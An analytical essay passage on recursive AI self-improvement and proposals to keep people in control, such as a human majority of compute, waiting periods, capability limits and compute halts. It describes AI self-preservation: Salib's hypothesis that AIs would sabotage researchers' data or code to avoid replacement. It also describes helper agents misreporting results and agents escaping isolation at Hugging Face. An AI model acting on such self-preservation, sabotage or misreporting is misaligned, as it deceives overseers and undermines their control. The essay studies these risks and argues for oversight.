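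Salvaggio also compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker, where the sound repeats until it becomes noise. AI agents are usually many copies of one model, so without new input they tend to settle on the same tasks and ideas. He considers the variety they would need difficult but not impossible to achieve. He therefore claims that runaway self-improvement has not happened and that the usual evidence gives little reason to expect it.

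The vagueness of the term affects the sceptics too. In July, METR (2026) found that Lambert reserves "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so he can deny that it is coming while accepting that AI helps build better AI. Recursive self-improvement may also have no clear starting point. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that responsibility may pass to AI gradually, without an obvious last model built by people.

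A process can be dangerous even if people disagree about what to call it. METR avoids using the term in a technical sense and instead asks how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Nobody knows the answer yet.

Poor measurement can hide acceleration as well as exaggerate it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research. It found that a survey of how the company's staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems such as its sample size and question framing. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. Salvaggio is right that better scores on coding tests don't establish that a runaway loop has begun, but they also don't establish that one is far off.

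### Two unpublished papers

The summer experiment that Salvaggio cites is the best test so far of whether AI can do research without a fixed target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers, and the people who graded their work had spent months on the same questions.

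One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments, its own computer and full web access. Its task was to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers on the usual scale from 1 to 6. They gave the one on personas a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

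The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The literature reviews impressed the reviewers, who said the agents' first hypotheses were much like their own early ideas.

The agents struggled when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their papers were not good enough, they added caveats rather than starting again. The agent working on tables tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which its human reviewer called "highly non-scientific". Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

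A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, later used different software to attempt the question about tables and failed in most of the same ways, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make their papers look better, so Clark's worry that AI will learn to cheat did not come true here. Some of the helper agents did misreport results, but the main agents caught every case that the researchers found.

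The sample was only two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team had already said publicly that imminent runaway self-improvement was unlikely, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report instead that they had made no progress. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

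A bigger limitation is that nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on this kind of research. If Clark is right that most progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks, AI could speed up its own development while still writing bad conference papers. The experiment is good evidence that AI could not yet do the whole job in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that AI will be unable to do it later, or that AI must do the whole job to speed up its own development.

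### Would an AI want a successor?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that runaway self-improvement is unlikely because an AI able to improve itself would usually have good reason not to. He doesn't claim that self-improvement would be impossible or even difficult. He says readers can treat words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors, because a system that pursues goals would behave as if it had such reasons.

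He begins with the standard argument that advanced AI threatens people. A very capable system could have almost any aim, and keeping itself running and gathering resources would help it achieve that aim. It is also hard to make sure that its aims match its maker's. The same argument applies when the maker is an AI. For example, if an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable AI to collect steel, the new system might start by dismantling the first one's hardware.

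Giving its successor the same goal won't help the first AI avoid this if each system earns a reward only for the paper clips it makes itself, because the two will compete for metal. Salib thinks that a shared reward, where a paper clip made by either counts for both, would also fail, because a system doesn't always learn to value what its training rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required keys. It learned to value the keys as well, and kept collecting them even when it had far more than it could use.

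In the same way, the first AI might have come to value bending metal into paper clips, while its successor discovers that casting them is faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips but fail by the first AI's standards. The first AI also couldn't copy its real aims into the successor, because they are spread over billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to read.

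Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself and aligning a successor with its own aims. Most people can understand why advanced AI might be dangerous, a small number can improve on the best systems, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib expects AI to gain the abilities in the same order, from easiest to hardest. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems can influence it. They might cooperate to stop people from building something more capable, for example by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code.

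The argument fails if AI can align its successors. An AI that could pass on its own aims would no longer have a reason to hold back and would have a good reason to go ahead, because a more capable successor would be better at achieving those aims. Salib accepts this, and rates as highly dangerous three of the six possible orders in which AI could gain the relevant abilities. In all three, AI learns to align its successors before it recognises the danger, so it never has a reason to stop.

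Salib replies that if alignment were that easy, people would probably solve it soon too, and AI would then build successors that shared human aims. But alignment may be easier for an AI than for people. An AI could run thousands of copies of itself to test each small change, and it would have to preserve only its own aims, however odd. People have to specify what they want, which is complicated and disputed, and then get a system to adopt it. Salib thinks the AI's advantages mostly disappear as long as nobody, including the AI, can read a model's aims from its parameters. If AI learned to do that before people did, it could improve itself quickly in pursuit of aims that people do not share.

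His argument also doesn't cover AI that builds a successor because people tell it to. He excludes systems with no awareness of their own goals, and he concedes that people might themselves push AI past human ability. When he was writing, GPT-4 could already explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one. More recent models still work on their successors when their developers ask them to, perhaps because they have no lasting aims that a successor could threaten.

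Even if Salib is right, that conclusion is not entirely reassuring. If AI systems secretly sabotaged research to avoid being replaced, they would prevent an intelligence explosion, but people would no longer be directing the research.

### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

AI has already done some things that sceptics doubted it could do. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The agents fixed every problem but one, a known bug in the software that ran them. In 2024, Salib wrote that GPT-4 did not seem very good at machine-learning research. Two years later, Claude agents outperformed the two human researchers in Anthropic's supervision experiment. In March 2026, Lambert found it unclear which tasks models would master that year beyond coding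 and operating a computer by typed commands. By the summer, agents were writing literature reviews that impressed specialists.

These misses matter less for Salib's argument, which assumes that AI will become good at research, and for Lambert's, which depends on whether losses grow as more agents join. They matter more for the claim that the agents' poor judgement in the summer experiment is permanent. The pilot runs used the same model without extended reasoning and produced papers too poor to send to the reviewers. With extended reasoning, the papers were better but still clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues think that more reasoning might help further, but they doubt that more time or money would have changed the result.

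## The proposal that people direct most compute

The proposal is that people, rather than AI systems, should always direct most compute. AI needs chips to improve, whether explosively or gradually, so the rule would apply in either case. Nobody seems to have published a fuller version, and it is unclear who first proposed it.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has publicly taken a position close to this proposal. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that society and AI models would evolve together, with people firmly in charge, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. In early November he wrote on X that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must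 set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

On 30 November OpenAI published an essay saying it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of the future. The company proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and these limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. The essay does not mention shares of compute. The majority rule is also stricter in one respect, because the word "always" does not allow the limit to rise. The rule fits Altman's stated views, but this does not establish that he wrote it.

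Two older ideas from OpenAI resemble the rule but have different purposes. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) reported that Altman once suggested giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget" to spread the benefits of very capable AI widely. That would divide compute among people, whereas the majority rule divides it between people and AI. In 2023 OpenAI also promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence, a purpose it called critical, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept this promise. That is a reason for some suspicion of a voluntary promise about more than half of a laboratory's compute.

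### Most of whose compute?

"Most compute" could mean most of the world's compute, most of each laboratory's compute, or most of the compute that goes into AI research. These would be very different rules. In the invented laboratory with 100,000 chips, customers use 40,000, experiments use 30,000, a final training run uses 20,000 and internal agents use 10,000. Suppose customers direct the chips that serve them, and agents direct the chips they run on and the 20,000 of the experiment chips whose jobs they launch. AI then directs 30,000 chips.

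If the majority were measured worldwide, this laboratory could hand all of its compute over to AI. If it had 5% of the world's compute, people could still direct the other 95%. The rule would be broken only if AI directed half or more of the world's compute, but companies could reach that point without any one of them being clearly at fault. If six companies each had 10% and all six handed it over, AI would direct 60%, and each company could point out that its own share was small.

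Somebody would therefore have to add up the shares and decide who must cut back. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, for AI projects above a threshold of capability or resources. The authority would inspect systems and require audits. OpenAI thought that tracking compute and energy use could help make this workable. A worldwide majority rule would need a similar body that could also ration AI-directed compute among companies and countries.

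Responsibility would be simpler to assign if people had to direct a majority of each laboratory's compute, since each company would be responsible only for its own chips. The rule would forbid the hypothetical company from giving a model fifty thousand chips and telling it to build a successor, if those chips were at least half of what the company had. But customers' chips would count towards the human share. In the invented laboratory, customers direct 40,000 of the 100,000 chips, so staff would need to direct only 10,001 of the 60,000 used for research. AI could direct the other 49,999, or 83% of the research. If the company attracted enough customers to fill just over half of its chips, it could hand all of its research to AI. A laboratory with no customers would face a much tighter limit, even though having customers does not make research safer.

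Requiring people to direct most research compute would close that gap, because customers' compute would not count. The invented laboratory would narrowly break this rule, since people direct exactly half of its 60,000 research chips and AI directs the other 30,000. The laboratory could give agents more research compute only if people also directed more of it. However, the rule would allow AI to direct any amount of compute outside research, so customers could still hand whole businesses over to agents.

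The proposal would also let a laboratory meet its quota with very few human decisions. If one person approved a final training run on 31,000 of the 60,000 chips, AI could direct every experiment that led up to it. The proposal would also permit strong recursion on the minority of chips that AI directs, which matters only if those chips are enough to build a better successor.

The research version is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement because it applies to the work that produces new models. The worldwide version more closely addresses the broader fear that people will stop running the world, so someone worried about both would need both rules.

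### Why a majority might help

Whatever its aims, an AI system needs chips to do anything on a large scale, including running copies of itself, testing ideas and training a successor. Keeping most chips under people's direction would limit all of these without anyone having to discover the system's aims. This is a considerable advantage because nobody has a dependable way to discover or control those aims. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

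Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* makes a similar argument for containing AI as well as aligning it. If a system keeps improving itself, nobody can know in advance what it will become, so it would be unwise to rely only on its good intentions.

The advantage disappears if AI can take more than its share of compute. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to work in isolation, and a rule about who directs chips would not have stopped them. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) lists "sandboxing", or sealing a model off from other computers, among the unsolved problems Altman discussed. A laboratory that cannot keep an AI system inside a sandbox would probably also fail to hold it to a compute quota.

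Another difficulty, which better security would not remove, is that the chips people direct may run the same model as the chips AI directs. People would then nominally direct most of the compute, but they would depend on a model with the same flaws. To use their majority as a check on AI, they would need to do the checking with different models, or understand enough to notice when a model is misleading them.

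The rule also does not require measuring intelligence. A limit on how capable AI may become requires a test of capability that laboratories agree on and that remains reliable as models change. Chips are relatively easy to count because they are physical objects in buildings with electricity meters, and laboratories already keep records of which jobs run on them. Deciding which chips people direct is much harder.

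A numerical limit could help prevent a gradual loss of control. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman thinks control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design. If each team in a laboratory lets its agents run slightly more of the work every month, no single decision looks like a handover, and there is no obvious moment to object. If the laboratory has to report the share of compute that AI directs, managers can see it rise from 20% to 30% to 40%, and they know in advance where it has to stop.

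People would also get more practice at directing research. Chan and colleagues worry that researchers who do less of the work will lose the skill to find and fix problems. A laboratory that had to keep most of its research under human direction would need enough people who understood that research. This would help only if people made the choices themselves, since approving an agent's suggestions does not prepare them well to work without it.

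The majority rule would leave AI useful as a tool. Customers could still ask AI to write programs or look for new drugs, and laboratories could still use it to speed up their research. Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human that AI tools would remain an enormous industry even under caps on compute meant to prevent superintelligence. The rule is less strict than such caps because it does not limit total compute.

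AI companies might give up very little at first by following a rule that people direct most compute. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, OpenAI's president estimates that 10 million to 20 million people use agents, compared with about a billion who use ChatGPT, and predicts that there will not be enough compute to meet demand. If people want more compute than exists, their own requests could easily fill more than half of it. The rule would start to matter later, when a company found that its agents could make better use of the chips than its customers or researchers could, which would also give the company its strongest reason to break the rule.

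### Why half?

One reason to choose a majority, rather than a third or two thirds, comes from a forecast that Altman made in February 2026. He said that by the end of 2028 data centres might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. Let the capacity of all people be 1, let the capacity of data centres be *M*, and let AI direct a share *s* of the data centres. The fraction of all intellectual capacity that AI directs is:

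*sM* ÷ (1 + *M*)

If AI directs all the data centres, *s* is 1, and the fraction passes one half once *M* exceeds 1. On Altman's forecast, that could happen by the end of 2028. But if AI directs less than half of the data centres, the fraction stays below one half no matter how large *M* becomes. For example, if *s* is 0.4, AI directs 20% of all intellectual capacity when *M* is 1 and 36% when *M* is 9, and it never reaches 40%.

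So Altman's forecast could come true while people still directed most of the world's thinking. But if *M* is 9, people would be directing machines with 5.4 times their own capacity. The calculation also assumes that intellectual capacity is proportional to compute, which is a rough guess. The calculation explains why one half might seem a natural threshold, but it does not show that people could direct that much machine thinking in any serious sense.

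### Should direction pass to AI?

The opposing view is that people should hand over direction, at least in part, once AI is well enough aligned. Critics have begun to call this "handoverism".

There is a good case for letting an AI system direct most of the compute if it really shares people's aims and is better than they are at choosing research. If people direct most of it anyway, they will make worse choices, and treatments for diseases will arrive later than they could have. Safety research might suffer too. According to Patel's summary of Christiano's views, the hope is that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and they would need compute to do it.

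An aligned AI might also need a large share of the compute to defend people against a misaligned one. If careful companies obeyed the majority rule but a criminal group or a hostile government ignored it, the rule would hold back the systems that people most want to prevail.

People who openly argue for a handover are harder to find. Dean Ball thinks this is because its supporters mostly keep quiet. His Hyperdimensional essay *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a Harvard lecture, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and decide where to invest. If these systems beat every competitor, including people assisted by AI, human involvement only slows the company down, and its owners have a strong incentive to hand over control. If this happens across the economy, people lose their leading role in commerce, and markets may eventually serve machines more than people.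 Ball thinks many people in the industry expect something like this and consider it unavoidable, or even the best available outcome.

Ball attacks that consensus, but his example also shows why it is hard to resist, since nobody in it has to believe that AI should be in charge. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon similarly says that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations keep succeeding by giving more of themselves over to AI. Unlike a promise by a single company, a majority rule that bound every company would remove some of this pressure, because an owner who kept people in charge would not lose to one who didn't.

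Predicting a handover is different from wanting one. Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes Musk's prediction that in the long term AI is "gonna be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans", since he finds it hard to imagine people controlling something so much more intelligent. It also cites Altman's 2017 guess that people would either merge with machines or be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.) Altman's statements in 2026 are much less accepting of that future.

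The most prominent accusation concerns Anthropic. Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives at other companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he believed in surrendering human free will to AI. He compared the idea to old arguments that an autocrat would decide faster or better than a democracy. Even if that were true, he said, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, and the same applies to government by AI. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who once helped lead OpenAI's work on superintelligence, has also disavowed the consensus Ball describes.

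Amodei's denial is narrower than it might appear, because his argument from legitimacy is about who governs, and nobody elects the research staff of a private laboratory. If an AI system takes over their decisions about experiments, no democratic process directly loses power. He thinks it is often good for AI to do larger tasks from start to finish, but he says people "may want limits" on how autonomously AI builds its successors, in case it improves faster than they can control. Anthropic said in early November that it did not think Claude could safely build one frontier model after another on its own, without people properly supervising the work or understanding it. These statements do not commit the company to having people direct most of its research compute.

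Ball gives a different reason to keep people in charge. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of his lecture, he argued that people built civilisation and are therefore justified in keeping control of it. In his view, AI systems may join the conversation, but it should remain a human one, an attitude he calls "human chauvinism". The argument will persuade people who already feel that way, but not someone who thinks the future should belong to whoever would run it best. The Salient objects that Ball leaves out virtue and so never explains what people should use their control for.

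Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, wants people to keep control and is more concerned with how they could do it. He would use AI to monitor other AI, and would try to keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never became powerful enough to endanger the world. He does not think the current path leads to that outcome. His plan would require some cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know of a good way to set or enforce one. A more pessimistic view is that every such plan will fail under pressure, and that the only real alternative to handing control to AI is not to build superintelligent AI. On that view, the majority rule would also be unstable, because companies would abandon it as soon as it became expensive.

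The best reason for people to keep directing most compute, rather than hand it over to AI, is that mistakes would be easier to correct. If people keep most of the compute and later find that AI is trustworthy, they have lost some time but can still hand over more. If they hand it over and the AI turns out to be misaligned, they may not be able to take it back. This argument is weaker if the delay is itself dangerous, for example because a misaligned system elsewhere is catching up. It also stops being a reason for people to always direct most compute once they can reliably verify that a system is aligned, which they cannot do now.

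The two sides are closer than the word "handover" suggests, because the majority rule would let AI direct almost half of the compute. Someone who wanted to give 30% to a well-aligned system for safety research could support both that handover and the rule. The two sides disagree about what should happen once the system has done well with its 30% and could do more with 60%.

### Which people?

One person who directed 51% of the world's compute would satisfy the worldwide version of the rule. That is an extreme case, but AI could concentrate power to an unusual degree. Brockman suggested in June 2026 that if the leading laboratories' models keep improving at about the same pace, the laboratory with the most compute will win. In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for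 AI* reports that in one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. If that firm's executives then chose how to use the remaining chips, people would be directing all of the compute.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that one to five companies might each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AI systems. About ten minds would then decide almost everything. He added that nobody can currently choose what those minds value, because nobody has solved alignment. If somebody did solve it, the people who run the companies would presumably make that choice. That would reduce the danger of losing control to AI but increase the danger from the few people controlling it.

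Altman has repeatedly warned about this. In September he named two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong: humanity loses control to it, or too few people gain too much power from it. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as writing that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. He may sincerely share the worry, but he also runs one of the few companies that could do this, so he may have an interest in directing the worry at his rivals.

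Supporters of the rule can reply that it addresses only one of Altman's two dangers, and that a rule against handing power to AI can still be useful even though it doesn't prevent tyranny. People can also remove other people from power in ways that may not work on AI, such as elections and courts.

The rule might help to spread power, depending on what counts as directing. Kokotajlo points out that whoever controls all the AI systems will not need other people. Past rulers needed soldiers and clerks, who could refuse to cooperate. Suppose a researcher who chooses each experiment can direct 100 chips. The invented laboratory would then need at least 301 researchers to direct 30,001 of its 60,000 research chips, and any of them could object, resign or warn somebody outside. If setting a goal counts as directing, one executive could direct all 60,000. A stricter meaning of "direct" therefore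 gives more people a say, although the executive can still dismiss all 301.

Enforcing the rule could also concentrate power. The Harvard Salient accuses Ball of wanting to restrict knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps to nationalise the industry, which it thinks would leave a handful of companies with a monopoly. This is a hostile summary of his lecture, but anyone who wants to limit how others use compute faces the same problem. Rationing AI-directed compute worldwide would require an extremely powerful authority. Inspectors who checked research records at a few laboratories would need much less power, which favours the research version. According to TechRadar, Altman complained in August that people frightened of AI's risks are too ready to trade liberty for safety.

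His older idea of a compute budget for everyone would fit well with the majority rule, because it would give ordinary people some of the compute to direct. But one person's budget would be far too small to train a frontier model. To train one, people would have to pool their budgets, and somebody would have to direct the pool.

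## Other proposals for limiting AI that builds AI

Some of the other proposals would delay the use of a new model in research, some would limit how capable models may become, and some would restrict compute. Most do not address who directs the chips. Two of the proposals appeared hours apart on 30 November 2026, one from the head of Anthropic and the other from the heads of OpenAI.

### Waiting periods

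Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require frontier companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. The law would also control speed, partly through a waiting period meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Whenever a company trained a model much more capable than earlier ones, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to develop its next frontier models. It could use the model for safety work during the wait. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In Dean Ball's terms, Amodei accepts weak recursion but wants to prevent strong recursion.

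Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The delay could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Neither wait would slow research by its full length, because staff could carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model does research *s* times as fast as the old one, and the wait lasts *w* days. During the wait, the old model does what the new one could have done in *w*/*s* days, so the company loses:

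*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days

If the new model is twice as fast, a 14-day wait sets work back by seven days and a 90-day wait by 45. If it is ten times as fast, the same waits set work back by about 13 and 81 days. The rule therefore causes little delay when a model is only slightly better, but it delays work by nearly the full wait after a large improvement, which is when people most need time to examine the model.

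Häggström thinks the 14-day wait in Anthropic's experiment is hopelessly short. Even if recursive self-improvement still needed six more generations of Claude once it took off, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to 84 days at most. Under the proposed law, they would add up to between 360 and 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Häggström's complaint is therefore much weaker against the law.

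Under both versions, a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of which produced a "much more capable" model or clearly advanced the frontier. An agency could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

The exemption for safety work is harder to police. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capability. A better way to make models follow instructions could count as either. Amodei would rely on the embedded evaluators to verify such commitments, much as government supervisors work alongside staff at some banks. The blogger thezvi supports the idea in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but says that laboratories have not given evaluators the full access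 an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Capability limits

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would limit what companies build rather than how soon they use it. They propose a ceiling on how far superintelligence may exceed people, made up of a series of thresholds. A company could pass each threshold only after showing it had sufficient safeguards. OpenAI wants the first test to focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

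To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests, and calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text, so a lower figure is better. Suppose that, as a model reads a passage of four words, it gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Its perplexity is:

1 ÷ ⁴√(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/4) = ⁴√256 = 4

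On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. A capability limit would therefore set a minimum perplexity, and a company would need to prove its safeguards before building a model that goes below it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, presented the idea on 22 November. According to Diario TI, he admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. If another company's model split the same four words into eight tokens and gave the whole passage the same probability, 1/256, its perplexity would be ⁸√256, or 2. The model would look much better even though it predicted the passage no more accurately. Laboratories could correct for this by counting characters instead of tokens,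 but they would also need a test passage that no model had seen in training.

Pachocki also admitted that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model that works through a problem for an hour can solve much more than if it answers immediately, even though it predicts text no better than before. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents using the same model wrote better papers with extended reasoning than without it. This is a serious weakness in a limit on AI that builds AI, because AI could become considerably better at research without crossing any perplexity threshold.

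Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's perplexity figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Evidence about monitorability is also hard to examine. According to the podcaster Wiblin, OpenAI says it has evidence that "looped transformers", networks that pass information through the same layers several times, did not reduce monitorability much. He wants Congress to ask what experiments the company ran to find out.

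Altman and Brockman do not say where the first threshold should be, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They want laboratories to agree on shared standards so that careful companies do not fall behind careless ones. Amodei would put similar thresholds into law, and a regulator could block the training or release of a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers this to caps on compute. He doesn't propose threshold values either, and would leave them to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, the federal body that Wiblin thinks is likely to regulate AI in the US. He welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure.

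A legal threshold would make a capability limit enforceable, but regulators would still need a reliable way to measure capability. The best defence of capability limits is that regulators could combine several imperfect tests and require a model to pass all of them. That would make the limit harder to evade, but would also give officials more discretion over who may proceed.

### Moving resources away from risky research

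Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose that a company that reaches a threshold put its staff and chips to other uses instead of leaving them idle.

They were responding to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies. It asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown or specify what pacing would involve. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes one interpretation from Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety. Eth compares pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

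Fist and Khan divide pacing into two parts. Policymakers would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If research passed that threshold, companies would get incentives to move resources from the most dangerous work either to research that makes further automation safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI faster.

In the hypothetical laboratory with 100,000 chips, agents launch experiments on 20,000 of them. Beyond the threshold, the company might move 10,000 of those chips to safety research and use the other 10,000 to serve customers. It would still use every chip, and its revenue might rise. The company would have a stronger reason to resist a halt, which would cost it much more.

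But officials would have to decide which research was risky, and much research serves two purposes. A method for finding why a model makes mistakes can help people make the model both safer and better at research. Companies would have an incentive to relabel their work. OpenAI promised compute for safety and did not keep the promise, which gives some reason to doubt that a company would carry out the move without outside pressure.

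In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed preparing before anyone needs to act. They called for laws requiring companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. They also called for better technology for verifying agreements between parties that don't trust each other. They would let companies decide how much of the underlying science to publish.

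They say they are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. If research never accelerated much, a slowdown would delay new medicines for little benefit. But if it did accelerate, jumps in hacking ability as large as the one that came with Claude Mythos might come weekly or even daily. They therefore look for measures that would have little downside or bring clear benefits even if automated research never became dangerous.

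### Compute caps and halts

Aguirre thinks people should stop well before superintelligence. In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep The Future Human, he proposes closing the "Gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. He would allow a program that bids in auctions on its own, or AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person, because neither has all three properties. Systems with two of them would need much more care. A system that could run a laboratory's research and build its own successor would almost certainly have all three, so Aguirre's limits would rule out strong recursive self-improvement.

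He would use caps on compute, among other tools. He would also want any system that acts on its own to come with a guarantee, which would state the probability of failure and give a good reason to believe that figure. Engineers provide such figures in other fields where failures kill people. He hopes mathematicians and AI tools will be able to prove some properties of AI systems, such as that a person can always shut them down, but he admits this is very ambitious.

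A fixed cap gets weaker as researchers learn to do more with the same compute. Suppose a cap permits training runs of up to 10²⁵ operations, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a company could stay under the cap and build a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations when the cap was set. The authority could keep lowering the cap, but it would need to know about the better methods, which companies usually keep secret. In June 2026, Anthropic recognised a similar problem in its draft rules, which apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company proposed reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing the compute threshold with one based on capability.

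Others want to go further. The institute where Yudkowsky wrote about seed AI, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Countries would introduce it in stages and would have to locate and monitor existing AI chips. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has suggested a temporary cut in the world's compute. A temporary cut would do less damage to useful AI than a permanent one, but somebody would have to choose when to start it and resist pressure to end it early.

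US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Wiblin expects a ban to become the main political demand if AI causes another shocking incident, because a ban is easy to explain.

The main objection to a halt is that some countries might not join. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that when Anthropic raised the possibility of a global pause in June, it said several leading laboratories in more than one country would have to agree. Scientific American reports that the company cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few specifics.

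The first political responses to Amodei's September essay were discouraging. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

thezvi replies that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states seems to apply to a pause by the US or Anthropic alone. It does not explain why a pause would be bad if every relevant country joined. He also thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow for some caution. Amodei has two further reasons for opposing a halt, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and thezvi finds the second poorly supported. Their disagreement is therefore about more than China. If Amodei is right that careful development can make the risks very small, a worldwide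 halt would give up a great deal for little gain in safety.

### Keeping the leader from using its best model

In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a much simpler rule, under which the laboratory with the top-ranked model must not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it (Howard, 2026). He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and that the leading laboratory could not use its best model to move further ahead.

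Howard does not want to slow recursive self-improvement but would rather "open it up and democratize it" as much as possible. He argues that if the company with the best model believes AI is improving too fast, it should slow itself down first. He said Anthropic was doing the opposite at the time by using its top model for frontier research while planning to hinder others who tried to do the same.

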